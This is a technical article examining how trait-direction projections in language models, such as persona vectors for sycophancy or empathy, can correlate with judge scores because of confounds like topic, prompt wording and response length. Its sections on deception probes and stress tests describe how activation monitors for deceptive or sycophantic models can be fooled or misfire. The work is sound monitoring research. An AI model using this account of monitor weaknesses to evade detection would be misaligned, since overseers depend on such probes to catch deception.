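# Confounds in trait-direction projections: how a projection can correlate with a trait score without tracking the trait

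## How trait projections are computed and how a confound enters them

A trait direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that represents a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from its input text to its next word. Researchers build the direction by comparing activations from responses that show the trait with activations from responses that lack it. The projection of a new activation is a single number that measures how far that activation lies along the direction, and people use it as a reading of the trait. Many papers call these directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and filtering unsafe training data among their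 uses.

Researchers usually check the projections by having a second language model, the judge model, rate each response in a batch against a written rubric, normally from 0 to 100. They then correlate these trait scores with the projections. A variable that affects both the scores and the projections can produce a high correlation, whether or not the direction has much to do with the trait. Such a variable is a confound, and topic and length are obvious candidates.

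### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum of these updates is called the residual stream, and with an open model a researcher can record it at any layer and any token. The length of the recorded vector, or activation vector, depends on the model. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, where each token's vector has 3,584 numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a direction in this space as a line. The point where a perpendicular from the activation vector meets the line marks how salient the corresponding feature is.

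The same vector carries topic, grammar, tone and whatever else bears on the next word. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 275 characters, such as an engineer and a ghost, in three open models and found the main components along which those vectors differ. Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, these components accounted for between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the activation variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suppose that the remaining variance, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the total, reflects content and syntax. Even the variance within the components may not be purely about character, since a ghost and an engineer differ in vocabulary as well as in disposition.

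### Contrastive extraction, step by step

Chen and colleagues published the standard method in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour as supplementary traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) traces the method to contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues described in 2024. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes that older method as recording the activations of many contrasting pairs at their last token and averaging the differences. In the persona-vector version, the model writes whole responses, and the activations are also averaged over the response tokens.

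*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) gives the fullest description of the method, which it uses in a website where people design chatbots and see a forecast of each bot's personality. Its empathy direction is a good example.

Karny and colleagues began by having Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, write five pairs of opposed system prompts for each trait. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the conversation starts. In one pair, the positive prompt is an instruction to show deep understanding and genuine care, and the negative prompt is an instruction to be detached and focus only on facts.

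The next step used 40 questions for each trait, such as how to support a close friend who has unexpectedly lost a job. The target model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered all 40 under each of ten system prompts, positive and negative, which gave 400 responses. This crossing is the main control in the recipe, because the questions are the same under positive and negative prompts, so anything a question contributes to the activations regardless of the instruction cancels in the later subtraction.

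A model told to be cold may not give a cold answer, so a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated each response for empathy from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept responses to positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to negative prompts that scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider this filter necessary for a meaningful direction, especially with weak models whose output is often incoherent. Sometimes no usable responses remain after filtering. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" direction from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the model refused to answer whenever the word appeared in the system prompt. The filter can also undo some of the balance between questions, since a question may keep its cold answers and lose its warm ones. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoid this by keeping or dropping each positive response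 together with its negative partner.

For every surviving response, Karny and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens at each layer, which left one vector per response and layer. What remains is a subtraction. Let $D^+$ be the set of responses that show the trait, $D^-$ the set of responses that lack it, and $h(x)$ the average activation of response $x$ at some layer. The difference of means is

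$$u = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x),$$

and dividing it by its own length gives the trait direction, $v = u/\lVert u \rVert$.

This calculation yields a separate direction at every layer, and the researcher has to pick one. Karny and colleagues took the layer at which projections best fitted the trait levels they had requested in a set of test prompts, a choice that can by itself flatter the final correlation. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, who steered models toward seven traits and studied the effect on school answers and grading, simply went about halfway up the stack. The adopters agree on the outline and differ in the settings:

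| | Target model | Instructions and questions | Responses kept | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karny and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5 opposed pairs, 40 questions | Above 50 for positive prompts, below 50 for negative | 20 |
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | 5 positive and 5 negative prefixes, 50 questions | Pairs with positive at least 50 and negative below 50 | 20 |
| Wu and Henriksson | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b | 5 variants per side, 20 questions | At least 50 for the intended pole and for coherence | About half depth |
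| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | OLMo-3 7B, at many stages of its training | 5 phrasings, 20 questions | Above a threshold for the intended pole and for coherence | 16 or 20 |

### Reading the projection

With the direction in hand, the projection of a new activation $h$ is the dot product

$$s = v \cdot h = \sum_i v_i h_i .$$

Karny and colleagues write the same projection as $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert$, where $a$ is the activation and $b$ is the vector before scaling. Sun and Zhang don't divide by $\lVert b \rVert$. For a single direction, this doesn't change the correlation $r$, because it only multiplies every projection by the same positive constant. It does affect comparisons of raw projections between traits or layers.

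Studies read $h$ at different positions. Wu and Henriksson computed three versions: the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the last token of the prompt. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reads $h$ at a fixed position for all inputs. Lu and colleagues followed a model's character through long conversations and averaged over the tokens of each turn.

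What can influence a projection depends on whether it is read at the last prompt token or averaged over the response. At the last prompt token, the model has not yet written anything, so the projection is a forecast that only the prompt can influence. A response average can also be affected by the vocabulary, format and length of the response. Karny and colleagues build their directions from response averages but read them at the final token of a system prompt, which lets the website show a forecast before anyone has chatted with the bot. This is algebraically possible, but it assumes that a difference between finished responses points the same way as a difference between instructions.

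### Tracking, correlation and steering

A projection *tracks* a trait if it changes when the trait changes and the other properties of the prompt and response stay fixed. Suppose a user makes a false claim about history, and compare two replies of equal length and similar tone, one endorsing the claim and the other correcting it. A projection that tracks sycophancy should differ between them. If it differs only between gushing and dry replies, it tracks tone rather than sycophancy.

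A projection tracks a trait if changing the trait would change the projection. A correlation between projections and trait scores describes a particular set of responses and depends on how that set was assembled. The same direction can correlate strongly with trait scores in one batch and hardly at all in another. For instance, even a good direction will correlate weakly with the scores in a batch where the trait barely varies.

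Sun and Zhang report a typical result. They had Qwen 2.5-7B play six economic games, such as dividing 100 dollars with a stranger, with a prefix that encouraged altruism, a prefix that encouraged self-interest, or no prefix. In each game, the altruistic prefixes raised both the judge's altruism ratings and the projections onto the altruism vector. A projection that tracks altruism should rise in this way, but each prefix also changed the wording of the prompt and, very likely, the vocabulary of the answer. No condition changed altruism while holding the wording and vocabulary fixed, so the results don't show whether the vector is a direction for altruism or a direction for talking about generosity.

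People also often support a trait direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream while the model writes and checking whether its behaviour shifts. Steering tests what the direction causes, but whether the projection tracks the trait depends on what moves the projection. Two recent papers separate these two questions.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, about real places and people and about ones that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A difference-of-means direction separated fake from real entities with an AUC of 1.000, where AUC is the chance that a random fake entity scores higher than a random real one. Yet adding this direction made the model refuse less and invent more, while the direction that did produce refusals was a weak detector of fake entities.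 A second detecting direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, also separated fake from real almost perfectly, although it was nearly at right angles to the first. Very different directions can therefore separate the same dataset almost equally well, so good separation does not determine the direction.

The mismatch between detection and steering can even be a full reversal. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three models and for five concepts. Some directions that separated text with a concept from text without it reliably suppressed the concept when added. These directions apply to head outputs rather than the full residual stream, so the rate of such reversals for ordinary trait directions is unknown. Still, how well a direction steers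 does not settle whether its projection tracks the trait.

### What a contrast picks up

A simple linear model makes the trouble with correlations precise. Write the activation as

$$h = T\,a + C\,b + \varepsilon .$$

Here $T$ is the amount of the trait, $a$ is the direction along which the trait moves the activation, $C$ is the amount of a confound, $b$ is the confound's direction, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. This decomposition predates persona vectors. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) writes an activation as a signal plus a distractor. The distractor includes both noise and the signals of other concepts, because both interfere with estimating the concept of interest.

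Real activations may not fit this additive model. In Sun and Zhang's games, selfish prefixes produced much the same ratings and projections as no prefix. They suggest two explanations: the model may be self-interested by default, or selfishness and altruism may not lie on a single axis, in which case one coordinate $T$ is not enough. The linear model is still useful because its assumptions favor the method. If a projection can fail to track the trait even when effects are additive and noise is well behaved, extra complications are unlikely to fix the problem.

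Now run contrastive extraction through the model. Write $\Delta T$ for the average difference in the trait between the two sets of responses, and $\Delta C$ for the average difference in the confound. The difference of means is

$$u = \Delta T\,a + \Delta C\,b + \text{(averaged noise)}.$$

As the number of responses grows, the averaged noise shrinks toward zero but the term $\Delta C\,b$ does not, so a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

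The confound stays out of the trait direction only if $\Delta C$ is zero. Using the same questions on both sides helps cancel what the two sides have in common. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that contrasting pairs can cancel shared features, but systematic differences in topic, style, format or length may stay entangled with the target. It adds that implicit imbalances can remain even after someone has deliberately balanced a dataset.

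In persona extraction, the instructions are a likely source of such differences. Wu and Henriksson's example instruction for apathy specifies "emotional detachment and minimal engagement", and a model that follows it will probably write shorter responses as well as more apathetic ones. Their instruction for humour specifies jokes, puns and playful language, which changes the vocabulary as well as the disposition. A judge that checks for apathy or humour will correctly pass these responses, since they show the trait, so the filter won't remove any accompanying differences in length or vocabulary.

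If a trait and a confound always change together, no analysis of the same data can separate their effects. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (2026) proves this for a case with four yes-or-no attributes in which the data contain only examples with all four absent or all four present. Such data determine only two averages, $m_0$ and $m_1$. The whole difference $m_1 - m_0$ could come from the first attribute or from the second, and either account reproduces the observed averages exactly. An extraction set has the same structure if every sycophantic response is warm and every candid response is cool.

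*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) makes a similar point about several concepts at once. If a method recovers the concept directions only up to an unknown linear mixing, each learned vector is a weighted sum of the true ones, and adding it can shift every concept. Undoing the mixing requires, for each concept, pairs of examples that differ only in that concept, and opposed system prompts seldom provide such pairs.

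### A correlation of 0.5 from a constant trait

Take $a$ and $b$ to be unit vectors at right angles, so that trait and confound have nothing to do with each other inside the model. Let the contrast raise the trait by 1 and the confound by 0.75. The difference of means is $a + 0.75\,b$. Its length is $\sqrt{1 + 0.5625} = 1.25$, and dividing by that gives

$$v = 0.8\,a + 0.6\,b .$$

The trait moved more than the confound did, so $v$ is mostly a trait direction, and its cosine with the true trait direction $a$ is 0.8. The projection of a new response is $s = 0.8\,T + 0.6\,C$ plus noise. Without the noise, a response with $T = 2.5$ and $C = 0$ gets a projection of 2.0, and so does a response with $T = 1$ and $C = 2$. The dot product reduces each activation to one number, so nobody can distinguish these two responses by their projections alone.

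Now test the direction on a batch of responses in which the trait is constant. All of them are equally sycophantic, say, but they vary in $C$, with variance 1. The constant $0.8\,T$ shifts every projection by the same amount and drops out of the correlation. What remains is

$$s = 0.6\,C + \text{noise of variance } 0.36 .$$

Suppose the judge's trait score also responds to the confound:

$$J = 0.5\,C + \text{noise of variance } 0.25 .$$

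Let the two noises be independent of each other and of $C$. The variance of $s$ is $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$, the variance of $J$ is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$, and their covariance is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$. Hence

$$r = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.50}} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.5 .$$

The trait never varied, so none of this correlation comes from it. A significance test would not reveal this, because it tests for an association without identifying the cause. With a hundred responses, a correlation of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce, so the test would correctly detect an association between projections and scores in this batch.

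The confound produces this correlation only if it affects both the projection and the score. In the example, $C$ correlates with $s$ at $0.6/\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.71$ and with $J$ at $0.5/\sqrt{0.50} \approx 0.71$, and $r$ is the product of the two. If the direction had no component along $b$, the projections would not vary with $C$ in this batch, and $r$ would be zero however biased the judge. It would also be zero if $C$ did not affect the judge's scores, even with a contaminated projection.

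*Confound-leakage* (2022), a paper on machine learning with confounded data, contains a simulation with almost the same numbers. A yes-or-no confound correlated at 0.71 with both a feature and the target. The feature and target had no other link, but the confound produced a spurious correlation of 0.51 between them.

Each route has some evidence. For projections, Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter system prompts gave larger magnitudes even when the content was equivalent. For scores, Sun and Zhang found that steering their model along a forgiveness vector raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in several games while the model's choices became less forgiving. The judge was evidently responding to forgiving language. If projections also pick up that language, it can affect both measurements.

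The correlation can exceed 0.5 when a study averages projections and scores over several responses to the same system prompt before correlating them, as many studies do. Suppose $C$ is a property of the prompt, so all $n$ responses to a prompt share it, while the noise differs from response to response. Averaging then divides both noise variances by $n$ and leaves the contribution of $C$ unchanged, so the correlation becomes $n/(n+1)$. With nine responses per prompt, the correlation is 0.9, even though the trait is constant.

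The size of $r$ also cannot be used to tell whether the correlation comes from the trait. Suppose the direction is the same, but $T$ now varies too, with variance 1 and independently of $C$, and the confound does not affect the judge, so that $J = 0.5\,T$ plus noise of variance 0.25. The covariance is now $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, and the variance of $s$ rises to $0.64 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.36$. The correlation is $0.40/\sqrt{1.36 \times 0.50} \approx 0.49$. It comes entirely from the trait, yet it is slightly lower than the correlation in the earlier case, where the trait did not vary.

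In these examples $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, so a perfectly controlled contrast would remove the confound from the projection. Suppose instead that their dot product is 0.6, as it might be if the model represents sycophancy and enthusiasm in overlapping ways. Extraction with $\Delta C = 0$ still returns exactly $v = a$, the true trait direction. But the projection is then $s = T + 0.6\,C$ plus noise, with the same weight on the confound as before.

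*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes between a pattern and a filter, a distinction that goes back to Haufe and colleagues (2014). The pattern is the direction along which a concept moves the activation, and a clean difference of means estimates it. The filter is the direction that best predicts the concept, and it tilts away from the pattern to cancel interference from whatever else varies. The two coincide only when the activations vary equally in all directions. With $a \cdot b = 0.6$, the vector $a - 0.6\,b$, scaled to unit length, has no overlap with $b$ and gives a projection of $0.8\,T$ plus noise. This removes the confound but also loses a fifth of the trait's signal. Finding this vector requires knowing $b$ or having data in which $C$ varies separately from $T$, so someone must have already identified and measured the confound,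 or happen to have such data.

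## Topic and prompt wording

Topic is easier to measure than most confounds because a researcher can sort a dataset by subject and count the responses. It can skew a trait direction if the responses that show the trait cover different subjects from those that lack it. Prompt wording causes a separate problem in testing. When a test set contains responses to several system prompts, each prompt can shift both the projection and the trait score, so the two correlate even if the projection cannot rank responses to the same prompt by trait score. Balancing the extraction data does not fix this problem.

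### Unbalanced topics in the extraction data

Xenos and colleagues deliberately created a topic imbalance and measured its effect on a direction. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that covers subjects from fishing to pharmaceutical regulation, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups by clustering their activations. They then built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural proportions of the topics, and the other drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group.

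They computed vectors from each dataset by grand-mean centring, which is similar to taking a difference of means. A concept's vector is the average activation on its own examples minus the mean of the averages for all the concepts, so the other concepts serve as the negative examples. They steered a model with each vector, and a judge model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 each for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

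Vectors from the balanced data scored 0.565, and vectors from the skewed data scored 0.306, which is 46 per cent lower. The skewed vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72 per cent of their squared length ($0.849^2$) lay along it. Even if the rest of such a vector were entirely the concept, and concept and topic varied equally and independently in a test batch, topic would account for 72 per cent of the variance in the projections, ignoring noise.

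The skewed data still contained a usable concept direction. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the topic component, replacing the vector $\delta$ with $\delta - u(u \cdot \delta)$ for a unit topic direction $u$, the score rose to 0.583. That is 0.018 above the balanced score, perhaps because natural topic proportions also tilt the vector a little, but a gap this small over ten concepts could easily be chance.

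This repair needs topic labels. Their own method, contrastive projection, scored 0.543 without them. It keeps the directions in which the target concept's examples vary more than the other concepts' examples do. Topic varies among the examples of every concept, so the method mostly discards topic directions, and the cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071. The method does need examples of other concepts, which someone extracting a single trait from one positive and one negative set would have to collect. In a separate test on 20 concepts, five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit.

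These steering scores don't measure how much a topic tilt would change a correlation. They also mix several effects, since a vector that pulls text toward the wrong subject scores lower on relevance even when the concept is present. The cosines apply more directly to projections, because they describe the vector itself and therefore what any projection onto it would pick up.

A direction badly tilted toward the topic that dominated its extraction data can still do well in a test on that topic alone, which is one reason to test on unseen topics. In a test on mixed topics, the tilt matters if the trait scores also depend on the topic. Replies about bereavement probably get higher empathy scores than replies about tax returns, so an empathy direction tilted toward bereavement would correlate with those scores even if it represented only that topic.

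Standard persona extraction uses the same questions on both sides, which makes a 90 per cent skew unlikely, but filtering can bring back a smaller one. For example, a toxicity direction might be built from 40 questions, ten of them about illness, using a model that refuses to be cruel to sick people. The filter removes every response to the illness questions from the positive side, while those questions still make up a quarter of the negative side. In the notation used earlier, $\Delta C$ is then $-0.25$ for the topic of illness, and the direction points partly away from medical vocabulary. A table of surviving responses by question would show this imbalance and would take little effort to make.

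Xenos and colleagues also tried their method on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. Across three models, it raised steering scores by 5 to 9 points out of 100 over the plain difference of means. The relative gains on AxBench were far larger, from 75 to 151 per cent. The gains on personality may be smaller because stray topics affect that data less, but there was also much less room to improve, since the unsteered models already scored 61 to 68.

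### When failures fall in one class

An imbalance can also come from the model's own behaviour. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, call one version of this the label-outcome confound. In their logical inference task, a model reads a premise such as "Alice is married to Bob" and decides whether a second statement follows from it (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, got almost all the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions, because it answered "entailment" whatever the second statement was.

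Yuan and Vlachos then built a steering vector meant to capture correct reasoning in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation on failures from the average on successes. But practically all the successes were entailment items and all the failures were contradiction items, so the subtraction compared the two classes. A researcher who looked only at the labels "success" and "failure" would not see that the two groups also had different right answers.

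To find out what the vector encoded, they added it while the model worked on 500 entailment items, a kind it already answered with 99.6 per cent accuracy. If the vector improved reasoning, these answers should not have changed. Accuracy fell to 40.4 per cent because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 items. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the output score of one label gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. The vector had its full effect when they added it only at the final answer token, and no effect when they added it only during the preceding reasoning.

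By the paper's formula, the vector should point toward entailment, but adding it produced contradictions, and the paper doesn't resolve this discrepancy. The comparison with the constant still supports the main conclusion that the vector shifts the choice of label, because that comparison doesn't depend on the vector's sign.

To remedy this, Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing successes and failures within each class, but that is impossible for a model that never succeeds on one class. Changing the extraction method didn't help either. A vector built from the main axis of variation in the same contrasts, rather than from the difference of means, still cut accuracy on entailments to 44.2 per cent.

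The same thing can happen with traits when researchers sort a model's spontaneous responses by trait score. Suppose a model flatters people about their poems but corrects them about dates. The sycophantic responses will mostly be about poems and the candid ones will mostly be about dates, so a difference of means will separate literary feedback from history. Contrastive extraction avoids this by asking the same questions under both sets of instructions, but its direction can still encode the difference between the instructions.

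### The wording of the instruction pair

Deception researchers have studied this problem with linear probes, which are classifiers that score each activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. The weights form a vector, so a probe's output is essentially a projection with a threshold. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of inputs that contained the same factual statement. The system prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one input and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers inserted the statements as the model's response instead of having the model write them. They left out the last five tokens, so the probes were trained only on the part before the sentence became true or false, such as "The blue whale is the..."

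They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens they averaged over and the layer. They then measured how well each probe separated honest from deceptive responses in other datasets, and divided the variance in AUC among the four choices:

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
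| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On Gemma, the remaining 23.6 per cent was unexplained. The 70.6 per cent is a share of the differences in performance between probes, not the share of variation among responses that system prompts explain. Its size also depends on how widely the team varied each choice. They wrote 57 instruction pairs, covering anything from white lies to forgery, but tried only three layers, all fairly deep. The shares might be quite different with more layers and fewer pairs.

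The wording of the pair still made a large difference. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark in which models face pressure to lie, the default pair gave an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than chance because the probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. On a dataset of straightforward instructed lies, the default pair already reached 0.984, and the best specialised pair added only 0.001. Testing the default probe only on this second dataset would have missed its failure on the MASK questions.

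Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception involve different intents. The match between the best pairs and the datasets gives this some support, but they picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. Another possible explanation is that each probe detects the kind of scenario its prompt describes.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of pair and also treats the difference between the two sides as intent. Because the system prompt contains the label, it uses activations only from the tokens of the truncated fact, which stops a probe from reading the word "deceptive" directly. But each token in a transformer can draw on everything before it, so the activations on the fact still carry information about the instruction. Without that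 information, the two sides would be identical and no probe could separate them.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests this more directly, using a game in which an obedient model lies to a rival when given a deceptive instruction. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its true answers. In a further control, the inserted responses made no claim that could be true or false, so the amount of lying was constant. The probes still separated the two instructions, which means they detected something other than lying in that control.

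A probe can also fire on wording that resembles a trait when the trait itself is absent. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence for deception and similar traits in language models, describes stress tests that keep deception-like wording but remove the intent to deceive. In some, the prompt openly asks for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. In others, the model speaks as a medieval peasant, whose falsehoods come from ignorance, or translates a deceptive line that someone else wrote. Deception probes often fired on these harmless responses. A trait direction built from opposing instructions could fail in the same ways, and a test that varies only the instructions would not expose the failure.

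### Between-prompt and within-prompt correlation

In a typical test, a researcher writes several system prompts that ask for different amounts of sycophancy, collects a batch of responses to each, and correlates projections with trait scores across all the responses. This pooled correlation combines a between-prompt correlation and a within-prompt correlation. The between-prompt correlation is between each prompt's average projection and its average trait score. The within-prompt correlation is between the projections and scores of responses given under the same system prompt. A researcher can estimate it by subtracting each prompt's averages from its responses' projections and scores, then correlating the remainders.

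With equal numbers of responses per prompt and the within-prompt parts pooled in this way, the relation is exact. Let $B_s$ be the share of the projections' variance that lies between prompts, and $B_J$ the same share for the trait scores. Then

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{B_s B_J}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_J)}\; r_{\text{within}} .$$

Suppose that 80 per cent of the variance of both variables lies between prompts, that the prompt averages agree perfectly, and that projections and scores are unrelated within every prompt. Scale both variables to have variance 1. The prompt averages contribute a covariance of 0.8 and the deviations from them contribute nothing, so

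$$r_{\text{pooled}} = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8 .$$

This projection would be no better than chance at picking the more sycophantic of two replies from the same chatbot, even though most readers would take a correlation of 0.8 as strong evidence for the direction. If the within-prompt correlation were $-1$, so that the projection ranked the replies to each prompt exactly backwards, the pooled correlation would still be 0.6.

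Pooling can overstate or understate a correlation. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) looked for signs of difficulty in a model's activations on inference problems in African languages, with language as the grouping variable, as the system prompt is here. For a statistic called angular dispersion, 76 per cent of the variance lay between languages. Its correlation with one outcome measure was 0.296 in the pooled data and 0.061 once the analysis controlled for language. Another statistic, with only 4 per cent of its variance between languages, went from a pooled correlation of $-0.009$ to $-0.127$ with the same control. Choosing between the two by pooled correlation would therefore have selected the one with the weaker correlation after controlling for language.

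Pooling doesn't always distort the result. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) computed correlations separately within each configuration of its synthetic data, with 20 points in each. For two measures, these correlations closely matched the pooled values. For a third, the intrinsic dimension of the data, the pooled association disappeared within configurations. The separate calculation was needed to tell which associations would hold.

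A within-prompt correlation comes closer to testing whether a projection tracks the trait because it holds the system prompt fixed, but the questions still vary. If questions about bereavement draw both warmer replies and more grief vocabulary under every system prompt, topic can produce a correlation within prompts too. When every system prompt is used with the same questions, a researcher can also subtract each question's average. But this removes some real variation in the trait, since a model may actually be more empathetic toward bereaved people.

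Noise also makes within-prompt correlations hard to interpret. When replies to a prompt hardly differ in the trait, errors in the judge's ratings make up much of the within-prompt variance in those ratings. If half of the within-prompt variance in both the projection and the trait score is independent noise, even a direction that tracked the trait perfectly would reach a within-prompt correlation of only 0.5. A low correlation is therefore evidence against a direction only if the trait varied enough within prompts and the judge rated it consistently.

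### Regressions on five levels of prompt

Karny and colleagues ran a test of this general kind on the empathy direction they built for their chatbot website. They asked Claude Haiku to write three-sentence system prompts that would express a trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level, or 25 per trait. They projected the activation at the end of each prompt onto the trait direction and regressed these projections on the requested level.

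The level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained 56 to 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 per cent for hallucination. These figures correspond to correlations from about 0.58 for hallucination to 0.95 for the trait with the most variance explained.

The regressions show that the projections respond to graded requests. A direction that only distinguished "be empathetic" from "be cold" might have put levels 2, 3 and 4 in no particular order. The fixed length of three sentences is a sensible control because shorter prompts produced larger projections in the same study.

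The regressions cannot show that the projections predict behaviour, because they use the trait level requested in the prompt instead of a trait score based on the chatbot's responses. A prompt for level 5 empathy presumably contains more words like "compassion" than a prompt for level 2, so a projection that reflected only the frequency of such words would still correlate with the requested level. Haiku wrote both these prompts and the instructions from which Karny and colleagues extracted the directions, so the two sets may share wording.

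The low figure for hallucination is just as hard to interpret. Karny and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the behaviour and to safety training, which may have left fewer good examples for extraction. The projection may also have been right and the requests ineffective. A model told to hallucinate at level 3 may not invent any more than one told to hallucinate at level 2, in which case the projections shouldn't differ.

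This design also cannot yield a within-prompt correlation. A projection read at the end of the system prompt has the same value for every reply that follows, so it cannot distinguish a chatbot's warm replies from its cold ones.

The choice of measure affects another of the study's findings. Eighty participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Karny and colleagues report that participants misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits the study could analyse. But the researchers compared the predictions with the projections, not with scores for what the chatbots wrote. If a participant's prediction of a bot's sycophancy differed from the projection, the prediction may have been correct.

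### Predicting the effect of a system prompt

Karny and colleagues have a good reply to part of this criticism. A user of their website who is choosing between two system prompts wants to know which will produce the more sycophantic chatbot on average. For that purpose, the between-prompt correlation is the right measure, and differences among replies to the same prompt are noise that should be averaged out. The direction doesn't even need to track sycophancy, as long as what it tracks correlates with sycophancy across the prompts people write.

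Real users write prompts that Haiku would not, such as "never flatter me, I hate sycophants". If the projection responds mainly to vocabulary, it could predict high sycophancy for this prompt, even though the resulting chatbot might be unusually blunt. A convincing test would use prompts from many people, including some that mention a trait to forbid it, and would score the chatbot's replies.

A study that relies on a between-prompt correlation also needs many prompts, because each prompt contributes only one data point. Suppose a study collects 40 replies to each of 25 prompts and finds a correlation of 0.5 between the prompt averages. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.75. Treating the 1,000 replies as independent would give an interval from 0.45 to 0.55, which is far too narrow.

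The reply doesn't apply to monitoring. If a company runs one chatbot under a fixed system prompt and wants to find the conversations in which it turned sycophantic, only the within-prompt correlation is relevant, because all of those conversations share a prompt. A between-prompt correlation of 0.95 would give the company no reason to trust the ranking of the chatbot's responses.

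## Response length and writing style

Even among replies to the same system prompt, differences in length or style can make projections correlate with trait scores. Length is easy to count, but it can affect a projection in several ways that have little to do with what the reply says. Some traits consist partly of style, so it is not always clear whether style is a confound.

### How length reaches the projection

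If every token of a response had the same expected projection, length would affect only the noise in the response average. But activations change with position. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) writes the activation of the token at position $t$ in text $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average departure from it at position $t$ across texts, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average departure for text $c$ across positions. The last term holds whatever remains. Suppose the prompt takes up the first $t_0$ positions and the response takes up the next $n$. The average projection of the response then includes the term

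$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_0+n} v \cdot \text{pos}_t ,$$

which depends only on where the response starts and how long it is. If $v$ overlaps with the positional vectors, two equally sycophantic responses of different lengths can get different projections.

Many current models encode only the distances between tokens, but their activations also carry information about absolute position. Part of this information comes from the start-of-text token, which is the same in every input. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), replacing that token's embedding removed 40 per cent of the absolute-position component at early positions in Llama-3.2-3B. The component may be weaker in response tokens, which come after a system prompt and a question.

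The mix of opening and later tokens also changes with length. Empathetic replies often open with a formula such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" before turning to practical advice. Suppose the first 10 tokens have an average projection of 3 and all later tokens have an average projection of 1. A response of $n$ tokens then averages

$$1 + \frac{10}{n}(3 - 1) = 1 + \frac{20}{n},$$

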